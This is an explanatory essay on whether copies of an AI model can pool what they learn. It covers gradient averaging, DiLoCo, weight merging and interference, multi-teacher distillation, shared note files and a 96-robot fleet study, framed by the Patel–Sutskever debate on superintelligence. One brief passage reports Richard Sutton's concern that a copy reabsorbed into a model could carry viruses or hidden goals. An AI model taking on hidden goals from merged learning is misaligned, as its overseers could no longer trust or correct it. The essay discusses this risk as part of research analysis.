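# Merging human minds with machines, and the advantage of AI copies that can pool what they learn

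## The argument that AI copies can combine their learning and people cannot

An AI model is a computer file, so anyone with enough hardware can run thousands of copies of it at the same time. Some writers on AI think this gives machines a way of learning that people lack. Each copy could learn a different job, and the copies could then combine what they had learned into one model that knows all the jobs. People cannot combine their learning this way, so a nurse who wants to know what an electrician knows has to train as an electrician. Proposals to merge human minds with machines, through brain implants or by running a mind as software, are part of this debate because they might give people the same advantage.

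The idea predates today's AI. Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) lists "transfer of skills" among the things a mind running on a computer could do that a human mind could not. Once one such mind mastered a skill, it could share that skill with all the others.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast about AI, has given the argument its current form. In November 2025 he put it to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever had just explained what he means by a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. He said that people start with a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and make up for it by learning all the time. The AI he had in mind would also learn this way, like a brilliant, eager fifteen-year-old who is sent off to become a programmer or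 a doctor.

Patel described two ways such a learner could become superintelligent. It might become so good at AI research that it improved its own learning algorithm. Or the algorithm might stay the same while copies of the model spread through the economy, learned every job at once and combined what they learned. Patel said that model "functionally becomes superintelligent" because it can do every job "and humans can't merge our minds in the same way". He asked whether Sutskever expected broad deployment alone to cause an intelligence explosion, a runaway rise in AI ability.

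Sutskever responded by discussing economic growth. He thought very rapid growth was possible for some time, since there would be strong pressure to deploy an AI that learns quickly. He found it hard to say how rapid, because the AI worker would be very efficient but the world is large and its parts move at different speeds. Regulation might also hold back deployment, and countries with friendlier rules would grow faster. He did not dispute that copies could combine their learning, and neither man said how they would do it.

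Patel returned to the point half an hour later and asked why the gains would not all go to whichever company first had such a learner. Sutskever expected companies to specialise. One would spend heavily to become excellent at litigation, for example, and its rivals would not want to repeat the expense. Patel objected that a single company could set one copy to learn each job. Sutskever called this "a valid argument" but said his strong intuition was that things would go differently. He gave no further reason, so the objection remains largely unanswered. Sutskever also expected diminishing returns from literal copies of himself, because research benefits from people who think differently. This worry applies most to copies that do the same work, since copies that had spent a year in different trades would at least know different things.

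### The argument in steps

Set out one claim at a time, the argument runs like this:

1. Copies of an AI can pool what each of them learns at work.
2. People cannot pool skills this way.
3. A model that pools the learning from every job has the skills of every job.
4. So it can replace human labour widely.
5. So a collective of its copies can outdo human organisations.

Patel (2025) had already made the core of this case in June of that year, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He also discussed the collective advantages of AIs in an essay on fully automated firms, published on the Dwarkesh Podcast site in January 2025. An obvious objection to step 2 is that people might also be able to pool skills if they could join their brains to computers or to one another, so the advantage would no longer belong only to machines. Sutskever himself raised a related idea, which he called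 "Neuralink++" (the company Neuralink makes brain implants), and said he didn't like it.

Patel argued to Sutskever that step 1 is possible because humans and digital computers both exist, and one only needs to combine the two. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that a machine could learn as well as a person and still easily merge what it learned with what its copies learned. Brains may learn as well as they do partly because they store what they learn in a tangled form that nobody could merge, and a machine that learned equally well might have the same problem. Nobody has shown, however, that good learning and easy merging conflict.

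Patel has since argued that the gains from adding copies diminish. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he pictured AI agents doing jobs and then bringing what they learned back to a "hive mind" model, a suggestion he credits to Beren Millidge. He wrote that the first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a great deal and the next thousand less. He doubted that the millionth would see anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed. This limits what a model gains from more copies in one occupation. But Step 3 depends on breadth, and a model could still gain a lot from sending a copy into an occupation that no copy has tried.

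### Weights, copies and context

To judge step 1 one has to know where a model's learning is. Current AI models are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output by a very long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers they multiply by are the weights, and a large model has many billions of them. Training sets their values. The training program gives the network an example, such as a sentence with the next word missing, and scores how wrong its guess was. It then works out, for each weight, the slope of the error: how fast the error would rise if that weight rose a little. Finally it moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

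new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope)

With a learning rate of 0.001 and a slope of 2, the weight falls by 0.002. One such step changes almost nothing, and a model's abilities come from an enormous number of them. A skill such as filing a tax return is spread over many weights, and the same weights are used for many skills.

A copy, or instance, is one running example of the model. All copies start with the same weights, and in ordinary use those weights stay fixed. Copies differ in their context, which is the text and other data available to each copy during a task. A copy can make good use of its context without any change to its weights. Patel describes writing an essay with a model, passage by passage. Its first suggestions are bad, but they improve after he has rewritten a few paragraphs and it has picked up his style. The model loses what it picked up when the session ends.

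Present AI models lack continual learning, which goes on during use and lasts beyond the session, as when a person learns on the job. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares them to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. One way to supply the ability is to keep training the weights after release, but new training can spoil old skills, which researchers call forgetting. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied this problem at Bosch, where models that predict maintenance needs had to handle 25 product configurations over five years. The machines produced too much data for the company to keep all of it and retrain from the beginning each time. Methods designed for continual learning cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. Continual learning is therefore already useful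 in a narrow task, but learning a whole occupation is much harder.

The need for testing is another obstacle. Before a company relies on a model, people test it, attack it to find faults and sometimes certify it, and their results apply only to the exact set of numerical weights they examined. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies the loss of that certification when the weights change, more than computing time, as the main constraint on continual learning in deployed models.

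People disagree about whether lasting learning has to go into a model's weights. Patel thinks it does, and gives the example of a student who tries to play the saxophone, fails, and writes notes for the next student, who has never played either. However many students take a turn, and however good their notes, the last one still won't play well on the first try. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, wasn't convinced, because a model's notes can run to millions of words, it can build tools for itself, and its user can send in the same student, in the same mental state, as often as he likes. The example also somewhat favors Patel, since playing the saxophone is a bodily skill and much office work consists of text. The dispute matters for step 1. If notes are enough, pooling is easy because any number of copies can read them, but if Patel is right, pooling means combining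 changes to weights.

In August 2026, Patel still treated continual learning as a future development in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. In 2025 he had given even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work on the job as well as a person does. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) site that he would say the end of 2028. Sutskever estimated that a system that learns as well as a human was five to twenty years away.

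Such learning may also take a lot of computation. In another reply to the essay, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and noted that AI training runs would soon use 10²⁷, some three thousand times as many. If machines could learn as much from each experience as people do, with the same computation, existing hardware would yield vastly superhuman AI almost at once. He concluded that machines must either learn less from each experience or use more computation on it. In the second case, a model might learn every job but do so slowly, because each lesson would take so much computation.

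### Three things that "merging minds" can mean

The reply that people could merge with machines is hard to assess until "merging" is defined. The word can mean skill transfer, linked minds or fusion, which would do quite different things for the person.

Skill transfer moves a learned ability from one mind to another without the second having to practise it. Suppose a woman has driven a taxi for twenty years and her brother has never learned to drive. After a skill transfer, he parks her car neatly in a tight space at the first attempt. He is still himself, with his own memories and opinions. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, describe a similar case, in which one mind receives another's memories and information but keeps its own way of thinking.

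Linked minds exchange signals directly but remain separate. If two people carrying a wardrobe downstairs had linked brains, the one below might feel the load shift as soon as the one above did, instead of relying on a shout. Each would still have his own plans, and either could let go. When the link closes, each keeps only what he learned while it was open, so a link alone does not necessarily make anyone more skilled.

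In fusion, two minds become one. If two friends fused, a single mind would remember both childhoods and control both bodies. Sotala and Valpola liken full merging to the reverse of a split-brain operation, which cuts the connections between the halves of a brain. They hope that, among other benefits, an economist merged with a physicist could notice a connection between the two fields that neither would have known to ask about.

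Patel's wording, that humans can't merge their minds, suggests fusion. Steps 3 and 4 require only the transfer of skills, though from a great many minds into one. An employer who wants one worker with the abilities of a nurse and an accountant has no reason to care whose childhood memories that worker has. Similarly, the rejoinder that an implant could link a person to a computer answers step 2 only if the implant also transfers skills.

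### Copying a mind and merging two

Copying a model is also different from merging two copies that have learned different things, though the two are easily confused. Copying a model means writing out the same list of numbers again. It works perfectly every time, and nobody needs to understand what the numbers do. Suppose that two copies began with weights W, and that a year of accounting changed one to W + a while a year of nursing changed the other to W + b. Merging them means finding a single set of weights that is good at both jobs. W + a + b is a natural candidate, but nothing guarantees that it works, because the two jobs have altered many of the same weights. If a certain weight stood at 5, and accounting raised it to 7 while nursing lowered it to 3, then adding the two changes returns it to 5 and undoes both. With billions of weights there may be room for both skills, but only experiments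 can show how often there is.

Writers on digital minds have long distinguished copying a mind from passing on what it learns. Sotala and Valpola observed in 2012 that earlier work on uploads, human minds run as software, mostly assumed that uploads could be copied but that the copies would then stay separate, with no special way to pass on anything new. Sotala also treated copying and skill transfer as two advantages, and said the second depended on how far skills come in self-contained modules.

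Copying alone would be valuable. A company could train one copy as an accountant and another as a nurse, then duplicate each ten thousand times. The result would be close to the specialised economy that Sutskever expects, except that one company might own all of it. But the company would not have Patel's single model with every skill. The ten thousand accountants would also begin to learn different things in different offices from their first day at work, and none of this learning would reach the other copies unless someone could merge it back. So the argument depends on merging, or on some other way to pool what the copies learn. In his August 2026 predictions, Patel conceded that pooling many diverged sets of weights into the main model may be harder than updating one customer's set, but said the problem would be solved in due time.

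Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), was less sure when Patel interviewed him in September 2025. He said an AI might send a copy of itself to the other side of the planet to learn something very new, then find that the copy had changed too much to be reabsorbed. He worried even more about cases where the AI could reabsorb the copy, because what the copy had learned could contain viruses or hidden goals, and a mind that took in all of it could "lose" itself.

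## How copies of an AI can pool what they have learned

Whether Sutton's travelling copy could bring back what it learned depends on how the copies pool their learning. They can combine what they learn at every step of training, or train separately and combine it at the end. They can exchange weights, answers, written notes or the numbers that pass through a running network. Some of these methods work only while the copies are nearly identical, and others still work after the copies have become very different.

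### Averaging updates during training

Developers already pool learning among copies whenever they train a large model. They run many copies at once and give each a different batch of examples. Each copy computes a slope for every weight from its own batch. Engineers call the full set of slopes the gradient. The machines average the gradients, and every copy then takes the same step:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × (slope₁ + slope₂ + … + slope_M) ÷ M

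Here M is the number of copies. Suppose one copy's batch gives a slope of 2 for a certain weight and another's gives −1. The average is 0.5, so with a learning rate of 0.001 both copies lower that weight by 0.0005 and stay identical. If the batches are the same size, the average is exactly the slope that one copy would have found on all the examples together. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI progress beyond human level, lists identical copies' ability to share even the raw learning signal among the advantages of digital minds.

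Pooling gradients requires a lot of communication between machines. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per number, a gradient takes up 200 gigabytes, and the machines have to combine their gradients at every step. Every copy also has to wait for the slowest one, and a single broken machine can halt the rest. Copies doing different jobs face a stricter limit, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes from the weights' present values and so applies only to copies with the same weights. A copy learning nursing and a copy learning accounting could pool what they learn this way only if they exchanged gradients after every small lesson and kept identical weights throughout.

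DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, loosens this requirement. Each copy takes a number of steps alone, often 30 or more, and then reports how far its weights have moved. The system averages the movements, applies the result to the shared weights, and sends every copy off again from there:

new shared weights = old shared weights + η × average of (each copy's weights − old shared weights)

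If η is 1, this averages the copies' weights. In practice, DiLoCo also carries over part of the weight changes from previous rounds, which improves the result. Because the copies communicate only once per round, taking 30 steps per round by itself cuts total traffic to about a thirtieth.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) went further in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, letting the copies send their weights piece by piece without waiting for one another. They trained models of up to 9 billion weights with eight separate groups of machines, and the results matched conventional training. One model with 5 billion weights averaged 69.8 on a set of text tests, against 70.1 for the conventional version, and its training needed about a hundredth of the network capacity. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that sometimes failed, the machines spent 88% of their time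 on useful work, against 58% with conventional training.

Quality falls as the number of copies grows or as they train apart for longer. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, using a small model of 178 million weights and holding total computation fixed. Conventional training reached a loss, or prediction error, of 2.881. DiLoCo reached 2.882 with two copies, 2.950 with eight and 3.355 with 128. With eight copies, the loss rose from 2.950 to 3.008 when they trained apart for 240 steps instead of 30. Combining the updates in a way that stops a few strong directions from dominating the average reduced the loss with 128 copies from 3.355 to 3.160. Larger models also lose less quality as copies are added.

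These copies all learned the same task, predicting the next word, from different parts of the same collection of text. Copies doing different jobs would probably diverge faster and be harder to combine than the copies in DiLoCo.

### Merging weights after separate training

Horoi and colleagues point out that DiLoCo amounts to merging models repeatedly. In the usual form of weight merging, several copies start from the same weights, each trains on its own work for as long as its owner likes, and someone then combines the resulting weights arithmetically, just once.

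The simplest way is to average the weights. A more flexible way is task arithmetic, which adds each specialist's change to the starting weights W, as in the earlier sum W + a + b, but scales the changes first:

merged weights = W + λ × (a + b + c + …)

Here a and b are again the changes from accounting and nursing, c is the change from a third job such as law, and λ is a scaling number that engineers usually set by trial and error. With λ at 1, the merged model gets every change in full. With two specialists and λ at ½, the formula gives the plain average.

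Merging shares only the weights, so a hospital and a bank could each hand over a trained copy without sending their records, though the weights may reveal some of the training data. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, found that merging worked nearly as well as training one model on all the subjects together and used a negligible amount of computing. If merging always worked that well, copies could pool what they had learned with almost no extra computing.

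### Why the copies need a common starting point

A very small network shows one way that merging can fail. It uses an operation called relu, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative number into 0. The network has two hidden units, which are the steps between its input and its output, and it computes

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x)

If x is 3, the first unit gives 3 and the second gives 0, so the output is 3. If x is −3, the first gives 0 and the second gives 3, so the output is −3. The network's output always equals its input. Its hidden weights, which multiply the input, and its output weights, which multiply the results of the two units, are both (1, −1).

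Swapping the two units gives hidden weights (−1, 1) and output weights (−1, 1). This network adds the same two terms in the other order, so it also returns x. But averaging the two networks gives hidden weights (0, 0) and output weights (0, 0), so the merged network returns 0 for every input.

Training does not determine which unit does which part of the work, so networks that start from different random weights generally settle on different arrangements. A layer of ten units can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders that all give the same output, and layers in large models have thousands of units. Merging such networks first requires matching each unit in one network with the unit in the other that does the most similar work, then reordering the units to agree. In the example, swapping the second network's units back is enough to make the two networks identical, but in large networks trained separately,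 some units may have no close match.

Copies that start with the same weights usually avoid the problem. Suppose two copies both begin with hidden weights (1, −1), and brief training on different examples moves one to (1.2, −0.9) and the other to (0.8, −1.1). Their average is (1, −1), which still works because each hidden unit has the same role in both copies. Horoi and colleagues give the usual explanation, which pictures a model's error as height in a landscape. Models trained from one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) tend to stay in the same valley, so a point between them also has low error.

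A company can therefore merge copies of its own model but can't simply average its model with a competitor's. The competitor's weights will be arranged differently, often in a different number of layers, so the two models have no matching weights to average.

### Interference

Merging can fail even when the copies start from the same weights, because separate training may move a given weight in different directions, as training in accounting and nursing did in the earlier example. Researchers call this interference.

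Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, measure interference at each weight as the variance of the copies' changes, which is the average of the squared changes minus the square of the average change. If one copy changes a weight by +2 and another by −2, the average square is 4 and the average change is 0, so the interference is 4. If both raise the weight by 2, there is none. If one raises it by 2 and the other leaves it alone, the interference is 2 − 1 = 1. Unlike opposing changes, which cancel, this lone change survives the averaging at half strength, and it may hold knowledge that only one specialist copy has. A method that treated all interference as noise could therefore delete useful knowledge.

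Lee and colleagues merged specialists from four families of models in 22 combinations. In 15 of them, the merged model scored near or above the base model from which its specialists had been trained. In the other seven, it scored far below. One of these seven combined a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist, each with 7 billion weights. The two had scored 84.4 and 81.8 on a test of school mathematics problems, but the merged model scored only 22.0.

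A score computed from the weights alone identified five of the seven failures with no false alarms. It also correctly predicted the outcome of 12 of 14 further merges before anyone tested them. The researchers then used the same measurements to repair bad merges by removing the parts of the averaged change that were small compared with the interference. The repaired mathematics and coding model scored 81.4 on the school problems. On a harder mathematics test it scored only 30.2, compared with 53.6 for the mathematics specialist and 41.4 for the coding specialist. The repair kept the merged model from falling below the base model, but the merged model still lost much of what the mathematics specialist had learned.

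More training can make merging harder. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), longer training raised the average accuracy of a group of specialist language models from 78.2% to 81.9%, but the accuracy of the models merged from them dropped by at least 2.4%. Lee and colleagues saw a similar effect with one model trained on Japanese web pages and another on biomedical abstracts. Continued training at a higher learning rate improved each in its own field but made the merge of the two collapse. This complicates the argument about copies in different jobs, because the copies that have learned the most are the ones one would most want to merge.

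Interference can also grow with the number of models merged. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) reports a measure of interference in the merged model's output that rose from 0.0033 with two tasks to 0.198 with four and 0.821 with six. Interference did not necessarily mean worse performance, however. Merging two tasks did almost no harm, and the serious losses came when six tasks were merged with their changes scaled up by half. The specialists in that experiment were no better than the base model on the tests used, so it could not show how much specialist skill a merge would lose. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) tested this more directly by adding other specialists' changes to a fixed specialist, which could make it worse at its own task. It reduced the problem by adjusting each specialist before the merge so that it kept its answers on its own tasks and answered like the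 base model on the other specialists' tasks.

Wang, Gu and colleagues give a more encouraging picture. They built 10,866 merged models from up to nine specialists, with base models of between 0.5 and 72 billion weights, and found that the average error across all nine subjects kept falling as they added specialists. It followed a simple formula:

average error = floor + A ÷ (k + b)

Here k is the number of specialists, and A and b are constants fitted to the data. Most of the improvement came with the first five or so specialists. Larger models had a lower floor and gained less from each added specialist.

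These findings are compatible with the failures. An average over nine subjects can improve even when the merged model does worse than each specialist in that specialist's own subject, which Horoi and colleagues describe as the common outcome. Wang, Gu and colleagues also kept the total size of the change fixed, so each of nine specialists contributed a ninth of what it had learned. Their subjects were five branches of mathematics, three sciences and programming, which have more in common than nursing and accounting do, so training in one may well help with another.

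### Distilling several specialists into one model

In distillation, one model, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of others, the teachers. This requires no arithmetic on the teachers' weights, so the order of their hidden units doesn't matter. The two small networks above both return x, so a student that imitated either or both would learn to return x.

Several laboratories now use a version called multi-teacher on-policy distillation to build their main models. They first train a set of specialists from one checkpoint. The student then receives a task, say a programming problem, and writes its own answer. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and choosing one. At each point in the student's answer, the programming specialist reads what the student has written so far and gives its own probabilities for the next token.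 The training program then adjusts the student's weights to bring the two sets of probabilities closer together. Over all the teachers, it tries to reduce

total error = w₁ × D(student, teacher₁) + … + w_N × D(student, teacher_N)

where the w's say how much each teacher counts, and D measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. To get D, one takes p × log(p ÷ q) for each token and adds up the results, with p the student's probability and q the teacher's. Suppose a bookkeeping student is undecided between "debit" and "credit" and gives each 0.5, while its teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then D is about 0.51. If the student moves to 0.8 and 0.2, D falls to about 0.04, and it reaches 0 when the two agree.

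The Chinese company DeepSeek describes the method in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and programming, then distilled more than ten of them into a single student model. DeepSeek's stated reason is that distillation largely avoids the performance loss often seen when merging weights. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model distilled from five specialists and notes the same problem with averaging weights and task arithmetic, since improving performance in one field may worsen it in another.

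Distillation takes much more computing resources than merging. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Korean company Upstage combined twelve specialists of 250 billion weights each. These teachers could not all fit on the accelerator chips together, so the system kept them in ordinary memory and swapped in whichever one the current tasks needed. Each task went to only one teacher, so adding teachers did not increase their total computation. The size of the teachers' output was also a problem, because probabilities for all 196,608 tokens in the vocabulary, at every position in a small batch of answers, would have filled about 26 gigabytes.

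*Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared merging and distillation on the same six specialists, which had trained long enough to differ greatly from their common starting model. It measured how much of the specialists' average improvement over that model each method recovered.

| Method | Share of improvement recovered |
|---|---|
| Averaging the weights | 24.1% |
| Task arithmetic | 37.1% |
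| TIES (drops small changes, settles conflicts of direction by majority) | 42.3% |
| Distillation on the specialists' own answers | 24.2% |
| Basic distillation on the student's answers | 30.0% |
| Best earlier form of distillation | 79.8% |
| Full method of Liang and colleagues | 97.0% |

The basic form of distillation did worse than two of the merging methods, so its advantage came from how Liang and colleagues carried it out. They began by averaging the weights of the starting model and all six specialists. The average did poorly as a final model, but a student that started from it made guesses closer to the teachers'. The team chose tasks that a specialist could do and the starting model could not, and weighted every specialist equally, however long its answers. They also kept a frozen copy of the averaged model as an extra teacher, to stop the student from drifting too far. Without that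 copy, the share recovered in the main stage fell from 91.3% to 60.8%. The procedure took 585 hours of chip time, or about eighteen hours on the 32 chips they used.

This is strong evidence that copies that have diverged somewhat can be combined with little loss, but weaker evidence that the same would work for copies that have each learned a whole occupation. The six specialists averaged 73.7, compared with 70.1 for their starting model, so the method recovered nearly all of a rather small improvement. It also relied on suitable tasks, which came from the specialists' own training. For a copy that had spent a year in a hospital, someone would need to have kept that year's cases or written new ones, and the student model would learn only what the copy used in handling those cases.

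Starting from the same base model still helps with distillation. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) notes that specialists made from one base model share a vocabulary, so their probabilities can be compared token by token. Liang and colleagues' first step, averaging the weights, also needs specialists of the same design.

### Shared notes and skill files

Copies can also pool what they learn by writing it down, which doesn't change their weights. At the end of a task, a copy saves what it learned to a file, and other copies read the file into their context when they need it.

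Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*. Thirty people each did 20 writing or visual design tasks with an AI agent. The agent made a first attempt, and the person then corrected its plan, edited its files or sent it comments until the work was good enough. For some participants, a language model reviewed the person's corrections after each task and updated two kinds of file. A memory file held facts and preferences, such as a preference for bold figure titles. A skill file held procedures, such as the steps for writing a paper's abstract. For others, the researchers used the corrections to train the agent's weights.

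Both methods improved the agent's unaided first attempts, by 4.5% to 12.9% with files and by 4.5% to 20.9% with changes to the weights. Agents adapted to one person also did better work for other people, by up to 8.8%, so some of what they had learned was general knowledge of the trade. In writing and design, notes captured a good part of what could be learned from corrections, unlike in Patel's saxophone example, where no amount of notes teaches the next student to play. Weight training produced the larger maximum gain, which fits Patel's view that some of what a worker learns is hard to put into words.

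Notes are easy to share because any number of copies can read the same file, and so can another company's model or a person who wants to check it. One can also correct or delete a single note, whereas a lesson spread across billions of weights is very hard to change or remove. Notes become harder to manage as the store grows. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes how entries become outdated or contradict one another, and how a useful note can be effectively lost because the search no longer finds it. Reading more notes at once doesn't solve this, because models use their context less well as it gets longer. When a thousand copies write to one store, somebody also has to decide whom each note applies to, so that one client's preference for bold titles, for example, doesn't become a rule for every client.

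### Passing activations from one copy to another

When a network runs, each layer produces a set of numbers, called activations, that the next layer takes as its input. Unlike the weights, activations change with every input, and they encode the copy's interpretation of the text it is processing. A copy that has just read a long contract could in principle send its stored activations to another copy, which could then answer questions about the contract without reading it.

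Activations can carry far more information than words. In the Solar model described above, choosing one token out of 196,608 conveys at most about 18 bits. The activations behind that choice are 4,096 numbers, or about 65,000 bits at 16 bits each, though much of this may be redundant. The disadvantage is their size. For a contract of 100,000 tokens, the activations of one layer would take up about 800 megabytes, compared with less than one megabyte for the text.

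Distillation already uses a limited form of this exchange. For each position, the teachers in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* send the 4,096 activations from just before their final layer instead of 196,608 probabilities, and the machine that trains the student computes the probabilities from those activations. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a similar arrangement. This works because the receiving machine has the teacher's final layer, so it can convert the activations correctly.

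The small network with two hidden units shows what happens otherwise. When x is 3, the original network's activations are (3, 0), and its output weights, (1, −1), turn them into 3. Given the same activations, the network with the swapped units applies its own output weights, (−1, 1), and returns −3. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* makes the more general point that stored activations are tied to one model and its internal arrangement, and are hard to inspect, edit or move to another model. Fresh copies can exchange them easily, but copies whose weights have changed through a year of different work might misread each other's activations, and nobody could see the mistake by looking at the numbers.

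Activations also pass on the information a copy is currently using, but not its skills. A copy that received activations from another copy trained in surgery during an operation would have that copy's view of the patient. It would lack the trained weights that produced the view, so it would be no better at the next operation.

### Why a record of someone else's work may not be enough

A simpler idea is to record everything the copies do and train one model on all the recordings. Genewein and colleagues list the ability to store and replay such records as an advantage of digital minds but, citing Ortega and colleagues (2021), they caution that observing another agent's actions can be insufficient for learning how to act.

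One reason is that the agent in the recording may have known something that the recording leaves out. For example, a colleague might phone a copy that repairs pumps before each job to tell it which of two pumps is broken. If nobody records the calls, the recordings show only that the copy opens one pump and that this pump is always the broken one. A model trained on them learns that whichever pump it opens is broken. On a real job, it opens one of the two at random and takes its own choice as evidence that it has found the fault. More recordings of the same kind would only make it more confident in this mistake.

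How much this problem matters depends on how the copies pool what they learn. Copies that average their gradients avoid it if each learns from the results of its own actions, but not if they all imitate the same incomplete recordings. Distillation on the student's own answers helps because the teacher responds to the situation those answers have created. If the teacher also sees only what the student sees, it can't rely on information the student lacks, such as a telephone call the student never heard. Written notes can supply the missing information, provided that the copy records that someone told it which pump to open.

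## How well pooling works in practice

A recording can mislead a learner when the recorded agent knew something the learner can't see. The danger is much smaller when every copy runs the same model and has the same senses. In that case, the simplest way to pool experience is to collect all the recordings and train on them. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a robotics team did this with up to 96 robots, which learned from one another's attempts.

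### Ninety-six robots with one policy

All the robots were two-armed AgiBot G2s, and they did five jobs at a table: arranging flowers, folding a T-shirt, handling a phone charger, fitting screws to a stool and packing a phone box. Packing takes two to three minutes. The robot has to put a manual, a cable, a charger, a case and a phone in the right places and close the lid, and an early mistake can spoil the later steps. A neural network called a policy controls each robot. It takes in camera images, joint positions and a short instruction, and produces the arms' next movements.

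People did much of the early teaching. They demonstrated each job, and the team trained the policy to imitate them. The robots then tried the job while people watched and took over when something went wrong, and the team also trained the policy on those corrections. On phone packing, training on the demonstrations alone gave a success rate of 1.7%, and adding the corrections raised it to 79.2%.

After that, nobody showed the robots what to do. Operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure, put the objects back and watched for danger. Each robot sent its finished attempts to a data centre, where a training program used all of them to update a single policy and then sent the new weights back to the fleet.

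The program used failed attempts to choose which parts of successful ones to train on more often. If a robot drops the charger while passing it from one gripper to the other, the program takes up to three seconds from just before the end of that attempt and searches the fleet's successful attempts for the ten stretches that resemble them most. It then trains on those stretches more often than on the rest, so one robot's success can help correct another's failure. With 16 robots packing phones, the success rate reached 86.7% with this search and 64.2% without it.

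The team tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had supplied no training data. With the largest fleets, success rates ranged from 93.3% to 99.2% across the five jobs. The success rate for phone packing rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, compared with 75.0% for people operating the robots by remote control. The table shows the success rate (%) for each fleet size. The "Start" column shows the policy's success rate before the robots began learning from their own attempts.

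| Job | Start | 2 robots | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arranging | 98.3 | | 96.7 | 99.2 | 99.2 | | | |
| Clothes folding | 85.8 | | 83.3 | 94.2 | 98.3 | | | |
| Phone charging | 60.0 | 40.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 97.5 | | | |
| Stool assembly | 81.7 | | | 75.0 | 92.5 | 93.3 | | |
| Phone packing | 79.2 | | 50.8 | 70.8 | 86.7 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 98.3 |

Larger fleets did at least as well as smaller ones in every job, but the smallest fleet always ended up worse than the policy it started with. The drop was only two or three trials in 120 for flower arranging and clothes folding, but in phone packing the success rate of the four-robot fleet fell from 79.2% to 50.8%. The team suggests that a small fleet's successes may not be varied enough to cover the situations where it fails.

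Each robot collected data for the same length of time regardless of fleet size, so larger fleets also had more data. The experiment therefore can't rule out that four robots working for weeks would have matched 96 working for a day. An earlier stage gives some reason to doubt this. When a single robot learned stool assembly from human corrections, success on the test robots fell from 63.3% to 1.7%, perhaps because the policy had adapted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. More hours with the same robot and operator might not have fixed that.

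Pooling saved a lot of time. The 96-robot run lasted from 10:37 in the morning to 18:30, with an hour for lunch, and produced 9,834 attempts in about 660 robot-hours. One robot working day and night would need four weeks for that. Something broke down every 22 minutes on average, but the other robots carried on, and faults took up only 1.3% of the fleet's time. The robots also worked without waiting for one another. The team estimated that the fleet would have made only a third as many attempts if every update had to wait until each robot had finished an attempt.

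This is good evidence for the first step of Patel's argument when the copies all do the same job. It offers little evidence about copies that learn different jobs, because the team trained a separate policy for each job and never combined them. The team also avoided the problem of merging weights, because the robots pooled their recordings instead. Some robots ran slightly older versions of the policy than others, but none developed its own weights that had to be reconciled with the rest.

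### Merging what different experts taught

It also helped the robots that everyone agreed on what a well-packed phone box looks like. Wang and colleagues tried to pool learning where people disagree, in a study of 30 people who corrected AI agents over 600 tasks. Half of the participants were doctoral students in computer science who wrote abstracts for research papers. The other half had experience in data analysis and made charts.

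The researchers tried merging lessons from only ten of the 30 people, five from each field. These people's agents had stayed the same throughout. The researchers combined the lessons from the session records in three ways. In the first, a language model rewrote the notes drawn from five people's corrections as one shared document. In the second, they trained one model from the beginning on all five people's data. In the third, they trained a small set of extra weights for each person and averaged the five sets.

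They scored the results by two kinds of criteria. Shared criteria were ones that most of the other experts also applied to the same task, such as backing up claims with numbers. Personal criteria reflected one expert's taste, such as a preference for or against numbered points. The table shows how the success rate changed, in percent, compared with an agent that had learned from nobody.

| Method | Writing, shared | Writing, personal | Writing, overall | Charts, shared | Charts, personal | Charts, overall |
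|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of merged notes | −4.4 | +1.3 | −2.7 | +2.9 | −0.5 | +1.1 |
| One model trained on everyone's data | −4.7 | +3.5 | −2.3 | +3.6 | +2.7 | +3.3 |
| Averaged weights | 0.0 | +3.2 | +1.0 | +3.6 | +1.8 | +3.1 |

All three methods improved the charts a little, but only averaging the weights also improved the writing, while the other two made it worse. With five people per field, the differences are too small to rank the methods with confidence. Even the best gains look small compared with the 4.5% to 20.9% improvement in the same study when each agent learned from one person during the work.

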